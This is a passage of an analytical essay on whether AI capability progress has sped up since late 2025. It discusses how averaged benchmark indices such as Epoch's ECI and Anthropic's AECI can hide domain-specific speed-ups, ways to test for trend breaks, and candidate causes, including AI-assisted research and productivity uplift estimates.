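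Scores on both have risen very fast. Globaia groups them with Terminal-Bench and a cybersecurity test, using data from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The best models scored between 1% and 20% on these four tests in 2024 and now score between 66% and 93%. Anthropic reported 61.4% on OSWorld for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so part of the rise on that test came before the disputed speed-up. The best OSWorld score in 2024 was at most 20%, which makes that part a gain of at least 1.8 units.

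The Stanford series for OSWorld and WebArena has only one point a year, so it can't show whether progress between two points was smooth or came mostly at the end. A break in the trend in October 2025 would fall between two points. Finding it would require monthly scores from a single harness, including scores for models from 2024.

OSWorld 2.0 results also depend on whether the scoring gives partial credit or counts only tasks that a model completes in full. On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would average 90% with partial credit but finish the whole task only 35% of the time. If it improved to 95% per step, its partial score would rise by 5 points and its full score by 25, to 60%. Both scoring rules are valid, but comparing a partial score from one release with a full score from the next can't establish a trend.

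Business software benchmarks are too new to show whether AI progress is accelerating. On AutomationBench, which tests models on workflows an office might automate, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra with 41.4%. Carbon's 12.5-point gain over Astra within a few months is large, but there is no earlier rate of progress to compare it with.

Published tool-use scores show rapid progress since 2024, as METR's 2025 comparison of domains did for computer use, but they are too widely spaced to show whether the pace changed again.

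## How an average across domains hides which capability moved first

Much of the argument relies on the ECI and the AECI, which each combine many kinds of test into one number. If progress has sped up in only one kind of ability, that number may hardly show it.

Suppose models gain 15 points a year in every domain, and then their progress in software doubles to 30 points a year while the other domains stay at 15. If software makes up 20% of an index, the index's pace rises to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 15, or 18 points a year. If software makes up 60%, the pace rises to 24. The same models would show a 1.2-fold acceleration on the first index and a 1.6-fold one on the second.

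The smaller increase, 3 points, would be easy to miss. In the comparison of public record-setters before and after GPT-5, the difference between the two slopes had a standard error of about 2 points, so chance alone would produce a difference of at least 3 points about one time in eight.

An average can also rise at a constant rate while some of its parts speed up and others slow down. Say software and mathematics each make up 25% of the index and other work makes up the remaining 50%. A company moves researchers and computing power from mathematics to coding, so software speeds up from 15 to 25 points a year and mathematics slows from 15 to 5. If other work keeps improving by 15 points a year, the index still rises by 15 points a year.

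If several domains speed up at different times, the index loses their order. Here each domain doubles its pace, but software does so six months before mathematics and a year before other work:

| Period | Software (20%) | Mathematics (30%) | Other work (50%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| January to June | 30 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| July to December | 30 | 30 | 15 | 22.5 |
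| From the next January | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The index seems to speed up gradually. An analyst who fitted two lines to a long series of its values would put the break in about late August, because that is the weighted average of the three dates. But no domain changed pace in August, and software had changed pace almost eight months earlier.

### One ability for every model

Epoch's formula for the ECI gives each model a single ability estimate, without taking a plain mean or assigning fixed weights to domains. How much a benchmark affects the estimate depends on how steep the benchmark is and how close the model's score is to 50%.

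On a benchmark with a slope of 0.12, between WeirdML's 0.08 and ARC-AGI's 0.21, one more index point raises a model's expected score by 3 percentage points if the model is at 50%, but by only 0.6 if it is at 95%. Until November 2026, Epoch estimated each model's ability by least squares, which weights a benchmark by the square of this increase. A benchmark on which a model scored 95% therefore had about 1/28 as much influence as an equally steep one on which it scored 50%. The Bayesian method that replaced least squares assumes less noise near 100%, which raises the fraction to roughly a quarter at typical noise levels.

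A benchmark's influence also grows with the square of its steepness. At the same score and noise level, one as steep as ARC-AGI has about seven times the influence of one as shallow as WeirdML.

The strongest models score close to 100% on most older tests, so their index scores depend mainly on the few hard tests that no model has nearly solved. Epoch AI now lists a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, which excludes models with results only on tests that are far too easy or too hard for them. But the rule doesn't require those four tests to come from different domains.

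This matters most for a model with uneven skills. Imagine one with an ability of 165 in software and 150 in mathematics, tested on one benchmark of each kind, both with a slope of 0.12. Its place on the index depends on which of the two benchmarks is still hard:

| Software test | Mathematics test | Software score | Mathematics score | Ability by least squares | Ability by Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
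| Easy (difficulty 130) | Hard (difficulty 150) | 98.5% | 50% | 150.6 | about 152 |
| Hard (difficulty 165) | Easy (difficulty 130) | 50% | 91.7% | 164.9 | about 163 |

A plain average of the model's two abilities, 165 in software and 150 in the other domain, would be 157.5. With the easy software test, the model's 15-point advantage in software almost disappears, because its score of 98.5% is close to the 92% that the formula expects from a model at 150. Real models take many more tests, so their placings vary less than this, but the error is in the same direction.

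Uneven profiles like this are common. In an early edition of the index, Epoch AI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 142.5 and GPT-5 mini 142.0. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 10% and GPT-5 mini solved 19%.

### When every company speeds up in the same domain

Epoch estimates each benchmark's steepness and the models' abilities from the same scores, so the fit can count a speed-up shared by all companies as steepness. Suppose scores on a software test rise from 20% to 80% while models' general ability rises by 10 points. The fit gives the test a slope of about 0.28. But the scores would be the same if software ability had risen by 20 points and the test were half as steep. Because the formula has no separate term for software ability, the fit attributes the extra progress to steepness.

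A test that covered both a slow period and a fast one would expose the problem, because one slope couldn't fit both. But few tests last that long. Epoch estimates that tests usually saturate in one to three years.

Epoch also publishes separate indices for software, mathematics and cybersecurity, which may show what the average hides. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, for software and mathematics Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' abilities, using the tests from one domain. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

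The domain indices take their slopes from the general fit, so they all rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Epoch warns that the indices can't show whether software has improved faster than mathematics over the long run. They can show a one-off jump, or a company whose models go from weak to strong in a domain.

Separate scores for each domain are also useful for comparing companies. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored higher on software than on the general index, and lower on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

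When companies' models have different strengths, an average across domains can hide a jump in one capability as the record passes from one company to another. Suppose an OpenAI model that is especially strong in mathematics holds the record with an overall score of 159, and a Claude model that is especially strong in coding then scores 160. The record rises by one point, but the best available coding ability may have risen by several.

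### What goes into the ECI and the AECI

Anyone can examine the ECI. Epoch publishes its list of benchmarks, most of the underlying results and the code. The list has grown quickly, from 39 benchmarks in an early edition to 41 in the version that Epoch AI's *Overview* describes, and to 59 by November 2026. (The same page discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the paper behind it. Epoch says the index itself is independent.)

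The mix of subjects has also changed. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI began tracking nine more benchmarks in June, on subjects including agentic work, cybersecurity, forecasting and research-level physics. Epoch then added another 13, seven of which went into the ECI. The score of a model that set a record in autumn 2026 may therefore reflect a different mix of skills than the score of one that set a record in autumn 2025.

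Hacking is the clearest example of a skill that could start improving faster without affecting the general ECI. That index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 of them to build its cybersecurity index. Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability caused much of the alarm in April, has a score on the cybersecurity index but not on the general ECI. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that doubling times for cyber tasks are getting shorter is therefore compatible with a straight ECI trend.

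Much less is public about the AECI. Anthropic started from Epoch's code and added its own tests, according to hugobowne's notes on Epoch AI. Most of the models in the data come from Epoch's public collection, but outsiders don't know what share of Anthropic's internal benchmarks test coding, how steep they are, or how the set has changed between system cards.

In spring 2026, Todd asked about the difference between the indices and couldn't get a clear explanation, so he guessed that the AECI leans towards coding and the top of the ECI towards mathematics. His guess about the ECI is plausible for that time, since FrontierMath was among its hardest tests. But it may not hold for long, because the balance at the top changes whenever a hard test saturates or Epoch adds a new one.

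Todd offered this difference as a reason why Mythos Preview looked ordinary on one index and exceptional on the other. But a reader of his essay pointed out that both placings use the same AECI scores. Converting those scores to Epoch's scale can't add mathematics tests that Anthropic didn't include, so the two placings provide no evidence about the make-up of either index.

Comparing Anthropic's pace on the AECI and the ECI gives a rough test of whether its speed-up was confined to software. Suppose, for illustration, that software makes up 60% of the AECI and 20% of the ECI. If nothing else sped up, METR's figure of a 1.9-fold acceleration on the AECI would require software to have sped up 2.5-fold. That would produce only a 1.3-fold acceleration on the ECI, but the September scores of Anthropic's public models give about 1.7.

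That suggests the gains extended beyond software, as does the shrinking mathematics gap. The test is weak, because the 1.7 comes from slopes between pairs of models and the weights are invented. It also can't show that the gains included work that people have to judge, since both indices consist largely of tests whose answers a machine can check.

### General and domain factors

Whether one number can represent so many skills depends on how closely they rise and fall together. Psychologists faced the same question with human intelligence. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has.

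AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, even across domains such as coding and mathematics. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories (1 would mean identical rankings).

Another method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then does the same for the remaining variation, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this to the data behind the ECI shortly after Gemini 3 came out. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, with coding and mathematics tests mixed together, so it looks like a general factor.

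A second, smaller component barely exceeded what random data would produce. It had high weights for tests of computer use and long tasks, and negative weights for vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness."

Epoch's analyst describes two worlds that could produce a large general factor and much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a company that raises it improves its model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but companies pay to improve them all at once because customers want all of them. The analyst takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced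 mathematics.

If progress in different domains has a deep common cause, a lasting speed-up in software should soon appear in every other domain, and an average across them would hide little. But if domains advance together only because of how companies currently invest, they can diverge whenever those investments change.

Other researchers disagree about the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* describes one 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another from the same year that found only one. It attributes the conflict partly to test sets that cover too narrow a range of abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index to rate each model on four abilities instead of one, because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which makes a single scale of difficulty unworkable.

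Correlated benchmark scores don't show whether different skills speed up together. *Epoch AI's Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that correlations are higher when the data cover many years, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task. Suppose progress in software sped up six months before progress in mathematics, but each new model was still better than the last at both. Software and mathematics tests would then rank the models identically, giving a rank correlation of exactly 1, even though software sped up first.

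Epoch's principal component analysis has the same weakness, because scores that rise together over time look like a general factor. The analysis also required a score for every model on every test, so Epoch filled in missing scores using the five most similar models. That probably made the skills look more closely linked than they are.

### Why use an average at all?

Averaging more tests still reduces noise. If each test scores a model with an independent error of 3 points, the average of two tests has an error of about 2.1 points, and the average of 40 has an error of about 0.5. Epoch's domain indices require only two tests per model, so some of their apparent jumps will be noise.

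It is also harder to train a model for 40 tests than for one. If a company prepared for a single test and gained 15 points on it, an equally weighted average of 40 tests would rise by less than 0.4 points. An index can also stay useful longer than the individual benchmarks in it, which is one reason Ho and colleagues combined benchmarks.

These advantages have limits. Averaging cancels only independent errors, so it leaves in any error that affects every coding test, such as a harness that suits one company's models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, argues that combined scores still contain substantial noise, which makes it unclear when a higher rank means a better model. Averaging also protects less against tuning when a few hard tests have most of the influence, because a company then only has to do well on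 those.

Epoch AI acknowledges that companies can optimise for particular benchmarks or publish only their best scores. It runs many of the tests itself and uses independent leaderboards to limit selective reporting. Anthropic's internal tests are harder for other companies to train on, but outsiders can't check how closely Anthropic's own training resembles them.

These are good reasons to keep the average as a summary, but not to use it to find out which skill moved first.

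### Testing each domain for a break

It would be better for analysts to publish a curve for each domain beside the index and check each curve for a change of pace. They should choose the domains and assign tests to them before looking at the trends. Otherwise they could put the fastest-rising tests in one domain, and its apparent speedup would be a result of that grouping. They should also estimate difficulty and slope separately for each domain instead of taking the values from the general index. The same models should take all the tests, in harnesses that don't change over time.

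Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which tested mathematics and WeirdML separately, is a useful template. Separate tests of software, computer use, cybersecurity and human-graded work would cover most of the dispute, though human-graded tests have few scores for older models.

Points on one domain's scale don't equal points on another's. Epoch fixed the scale of its mathematics index with the same two models as the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If every domain's index were scaled this way, every curve would rise at the same 17.7 points a year between those models' releases. This would hide differences in pace between domains before August 2025, but each domain's later pace could still be compared with its own earlier pace, which is enough to test for the disputed speed-up in late 2025.

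The test for each domain should allow for a jump as well as a change of slope, and account for the search over possible break dates. One way to account for the search is to simulate many series with the same scatter but no break, run the same search on each, and count how often adding a break improves the fit at least as much as it does in the real data. If that happens in 2% of the simulations, the domain's p-value is 0.02.

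Testing more domains makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent domains, none of which has sped up, and a threshold of 5% for each, the chance that at least one appears to have sped up is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so each domain would need a p-value below 0.005. The domain above, with a p-value of 0.02, would no longer count. This correction also works when the domains are related, as they are here because the same models appear in all of them, but it then misses more real breaks.

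The dates are worth comparing only after that, and a list of the best-fitting dates isn't enough. Epoch's 90% interval for the 2024 break in the ECI was 17 months wide, so a domain that seemed to move three months before another might not have done so. The analysts could resample the models many times, using the same selection for every domain, and find the break dates again each time to get an interval for the gap between two dates. Software would count as having moved before mathematics only if its break came earlier across that whole interval.

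Speed-ups may not have a single date. Epoch AI notes that they might be more continuous than its two-line fit allows, and says detecting them requires better methods. For gradual changes, it may work better to subtract each model's mathematics score from its software score and plot the difference over time. If software speeds up first and mathematics later reaches the same pace, the difference will rise and then level off. Irregular release dates affect both scores equally, so they would distort this curve much less than either domain's own trend.

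## What caused the speed-up and whether it will last

Forecasts depend mostly on what caused the break in each domain, and even dating the breaks precisely would not identify the cause. A company's progress will slow again once it has used up a one-time gain, but progress could keep getting faster if better models speed up the research that produces their successors, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement.

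A one-time gain and a feedback loop can look alike for months. The table shows how many points Anthropic would gain on its own index after October 2026 in three hypothetical scenarios, all starting from its recent pace of about 29 points a year.

| Months after October 2026 | Pace falls back to 15 points a year | Pace stays at 29 | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
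| 6 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 17.3 |
| 9 | 11.3 | 21.8 | 28.5 |
| 12 | 15 | 29 | 41.8 |

A return to the old pace would be obvious within about six months. A loop would take longer to recognise, because after six months it would be less than 3 points ahead of a constant fast pace, a gap that ordinary scatter could hide.

A feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research doesn't have to make progress accelerate, because each gain may take more research than the last. Suppose a model that is 10 points better makes research 20% faster, but the next 10 points take 15% more research than the previous 10. The pace then rises by about 4%. If they take 25% more research, the pace falls by 4%, even though AI is helping more than before. So AI could have caused most of the speed-up even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

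### The candidates

When only Mythos Preview stood out, Todd considered several explanations. It might have been a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up, or it might have trained the model with an unusual amount of computing power. The model might also have learned general skills that help with tasks of any length, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He thought a fluke, catching up or a large training run most plausible but couldn't rule anything out. A one-time expansion of reinforcement learning is another candidate. Apart from a fluke, each predicts something different:

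| Cause | What should happen next | What else should be visible |
|---|---|---|
| An unusually large training run | Slower gains until computing power is back on its old trend | One model that cost far more than its predecessors |
| A one-time expansion of reinforcement learning | A return to a slower pace once the expansion ends | The largest gains on checkable tasks |
| Catching up | A slowdown to the leaders' pace | Little or no bend in the frontier |
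| Skills that carry over to longer tasks | Time horizons that keep growing faster | Faster improvement on long tasks than on short ones |
| AI speeding up research | A pace that stays high, and rises if AI help grows faster than research gets harder | More progress from the same computing power |

Several of these causes could operate at once. For example, a company might catch up by expanding reinforcement learning and use AI to write the training tasks.

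### Gains that would run out

The evidence for a large training run was the price of using Mythos Preview, which Todd noted was about five times that of its predecessor. This suggests a model about five times as large. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's measurements, cites an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that computing power has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. If Anthropic also used five times as much computing power to train the model, the increase equaled 14 to 18 months of normal growth, and Anthropic couldn't have repeated it two months later.

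A run like that could explain a jump in April 2026, but it is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic's scores kept climbing into October. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic could still have changed how it used its compute, for instance by moving a larger share into reinforcement learning, without the total growing any faster.

Such a shift can produce very fast growth for a while. Suppose a company's total training compute grows 3.5-fold a year, and reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 30% over two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows about 19-fold a year. After that the share can't rise much further, so growth drops back towards 3.5-fold a year. If the fast gains came from this expansion, they should fade soon after it ends.

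*METR Time Horizons* describes a scenario in which progress starts to slow in 2026 and the time horizon returns to doubling every seven months in 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still have made horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend, putting models roughly two years ahead of it. According to the essay, progress would also slow soon if Toby Ord is right that models have improved mainly by using more computation for each answer, a claim that Ryan Greenblatt has disputed.

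The slowdown had not appeared in the best publicly available models by autumn 2026, and Anthropic's progress had sped up. This is evidence against the scenario's timing more than its reasoning. If Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning about a year later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggests, its gains might also run out a year later.

Catching up probably accounts for part of Anthropic's acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. Still, even 1.4 is a speed-up. (METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices of analysis.)

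One company's rise also affected the combined trend in revenue. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, combined revenue would have grown faster even if each company's growth rate had stayed the same.

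OpenAI's records of its own research work slightly support the idea that skills carry over to longer tasks. Between March and October 2026, the log-odds of success rose by 1.05 on tasks of two to four hours and by 1.28 on tasks of four to eight hours, so models improved a little faster on the longer tasks. This difference is probably too small to explain a doubling of the pace, and the records come from a different company.

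### How faster researchers affect the pace of progress

Judging whether AI assistance could have caused the speed-up requires an estimate of uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines uplift as fourfold if the company would be equally happy with staff using their present AI tools or with staff who had no AI help but worked four times as fast. That faster work would include meetings and thinking as well as coding.

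Faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor. Todd puts the likely uplift in spring 2026 at 1.6 and the resulting speed-up at only about 1.2. He doesn't state a formula, but the two numbers fit this one:

pace of progress = uplift^0.4

With this exponent, a fourfold uplift in researchers' productivity multiplies the pace of progress by 4^0.4, or about 1.7. That agrees with Anthropic's estimate that such an uplift would speed up progress less than twofold. To double the pace, researchers would have to become 5.7 times as productive.

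The main reason is that research also needs computing power. A project might need two days of human work and three days of training runs. If AI makes the human work four times as fast, the project takes 3.5 days instead of 5, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. Even if the human work took no time, the training runs would still take three days. Researchers could run more experiments at once only if they had spare chips. The formula is less strict than this example because it sets no absolute limit on the speed-up. Researchers with more time can choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, though each further gain takes a larger increase in labour.

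*My picture of the present in AI* gives two more reasons. Its estimated 1.6-fold speed-up applies only to engineering, which is one part of the research work. Also, better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. The paper therefore estimates that the engineering speed-up makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

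Other estimates of the exponent are higher. Kwa (2026), in a note on Anthropic's code output, cites Greenblatt's suggestion that it could be 0.55 for labour, with 0.45 for computing power. The estimates may differ partly because they count different work as labour, since an estimate for engineering alone has to allow for the other work that AI hasn't sped up. The table applies both exponents to several estimates of uplift.

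| Estimate | Uplift | Pace with exponent 0.4 | Pace with exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Kwa, coding agents only | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff, with Mythos Preview | 4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The results range from a barely noticeable speed-up to nearly a quadrupling, and most of that range comes from disagreement about uplift.

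### METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of it

METR puts AI's share of Anthropic's current acceleration at roughly 80%, a figure it calls very uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI by itself would have raised it to about 1.7. That would take an uplift of 3.9 with an exponent of 0.4, or 2.7 with 0.55. (Strictly, uplift must have risen by these factors since the earlier period, when researchers already had some help from AI.)

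Both values are far above Greenblatt's estimate from spring, so METR's attribution holds only if AI assistance has improved a lot since then or his estimate was too low. Anthropic did have stronger internal models by October. Its staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much.

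Staff report much larger productivity gains in surveys. In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a median gain of 2x from Opus 4.6, and the average answer for Mythos Preview was 4x. By October, according to The Indian Express, staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Taken literally, the October answers imply a faster pace than METR measured with either exponent.

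METR treats the October answers as very weak evidence. As Infobae reports, they came from informal Slack polls that people filled in with little effort, and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. This error was partly due to their inexperience with the tools, so it may be smaller among Anthropic's staff.

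People also count speed and value differently. When METR (2026) surveyed workers about their use of AI, they reported a median threefold change in speed but only a median 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of their work, depending on the question. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in five minutes instead of an hour has sped up 12-fold on that task. But if they wouldn't have spent an hour making the chart without AI, the gain in value is much smaller.

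### Eight times as much code

Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's memory or self-assessment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Kwa tried to work out how much research the extra code represents. He began with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

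research output = code^α × other work^(1 − α)

Here α is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI, which Kwa puts at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. They might instead be more like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other, or more like butter and margarine. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low for shoes and high for butter and margarine. Kwa's more general formula gives these results for eightfold code output:

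| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes with how useful extra code is assumed to be. If extra code were of little use, researchers would spend less time coding, so producing eight times as much would have required an enormous speed-up per hour. If it were very useful, they would spend most of their time coding and need a smaller speed-up. Perfect complements can't explain the data, because code output could then at most double.

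This robustness depends on each line of code being as valuable as before. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for comparable tasks when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is that AI makes code 1.83 times as long, which implies a real increase in code of 4.4-fold and an uplift of 2.1. His METR colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI might make code 1.5 times as long and that about half of the new code might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and, by the same formula, an uplift of 1.6, the same as Greenblatt's estimate.

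Kwa considers an uplift of about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate and thinks one below 2 is unlikely, but he says others at METR disagree. His model also assumes that people divide their time in the way that is best for research, but they may spend more of it coding simply because AI has made coding more fun.

Data from outside Anthropic suggest a larger discount. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. If Anthropic's research increased with its code at the same rate as releases increased with coding activity in that study, eight times as much code would mean only about 1.7 times as much research. The comparison is loose because research has to wait for experiments rather than for customers or a release schedule.

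The dates may be more informative than the totals. Kwa puts Anthropic's code output per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Even if those figures are taken at face value, his simplest formula converts them to uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. Raising these uplifts to the power of 0.55 implies that progress should have been about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 times as fast as before. Models take months to train, so the effect on finished models should have come later than these quarters.

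AI assistance can therefore hardly explain a near-doubling that began in October 2025, but it could explain much of a speed-up that grew during 2026. This fits both METR's view that other causes mattered at first and dprkay's guess that the pace kept rising through the year.

### The research that Claude leads

Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads reached 26% in August 2026. The index measures a narrower effect than uplift, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

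If that 26% would otherwise have taken 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, researchers could do 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. With an exponent of 0.55, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. The rest of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI would have to come from help with work that people still lead, or from projects that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

### Forecasts from a jump and from a loop

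The most dramatic forecasts extrapolate the growth of AI's role in research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Todd, who calculated from Anthropic's data that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

These dates depend on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in March and 26% in August rises by 5 points a month. It passes 50% in January 2027 and 100% in November 2027, which is close to Todd's dates. An S-curve through the same two values passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% in January 2027. But an S-curve can level off well below 100% if some research tasks remain too hard for AI, and two readings are too few to estimate where that would happen.

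A company that automates most of its research still needs chips. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

Forecasts from before METR's report were slower. In his essay on Mythos Preview, Todd thought existing trends would lead to something like human-level general AI and an explosive feedback loop in three to four years, or one to two if progress accelerated. He also cites the default model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which about two years pass between a 1.2-fold speed-up and the start of an explosive takeoff. That slower path also ends in a feedback loop, but on it today's AI assistance is still too weak to have much effect.

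In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 8%. Those forecasts were about effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. METR's figure of 1.9 is for one company's scores, so it doesn't mean that the field is two-thirds of the way to a threefold acceleration. But a doubling at one company in 2026 should make those forecasters raise their estimates.

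If the speed-up came mainly from reinforcement learning or from catching up, none of the loop forecasts follows from it. Models would keep their gains but then improve at roughly the old pace. Growing assistance from AI might later cause a new acceleration, but the speed-up since October 2025 would not be evidence that this had already begun.

### Telling them apart

The most direct test is whether Anthropic's pace falls back in the first half of 2027. If it stays high, the order of events matters more. If a feedback loop caused the speed-up, uplift should rise first and better models should follow a few months later. The large rise in Anthropic's code output in early 2026 should therefore be followed by faster progress in models that finish training from late 2026 onward. A one-time expansion of reinforcement learning would not produce this delayed effect.

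OpenAI's results would also help identify the cause. Its researchers have strong coding agents too, so a feedback loop that depends mainly on AI assistance should also raise OpenAI's pace, perhaps after a delay. If only Anthropic's pace stayed high, that would suggest a cause particular to Anthropic, such as its training methods. If both companies settled back to the earlier pace, catching up would be the better explanation.

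AI companies could learn more about the cause of the speed-up from their own records. A large training run raises scores by using more computing power, whereas AI-assisted research should reduce the computing power needed for any given score. METR saw Anthropic's data on algorithmic efficiency, but the public can't. Records of how researchers divide their time would also improve estimates like Kwa's, since spending 17% of that time on coding would suggest very different limits on research than spending 83%.

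An experiment would give better evidence than a survey of how much AI helps research. A company could randomly choose which of its research projects use AI agents for a month, give every project the same computing power, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which projects used agents. This could slow a company that is racing its competitors, and it would miss benefits that spread from one project to another.

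The price of computing power is an indicator outsiders can follow. Todd argues that it should rise as AI labour becomes more valuable, because chips limit how many AI workers can run at once. Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. Ordinary demand for coding assistants could also raise prices, so a rise would be better evidence of a loop if AI companies were also using a growing share of their chips for research rather than for customers.
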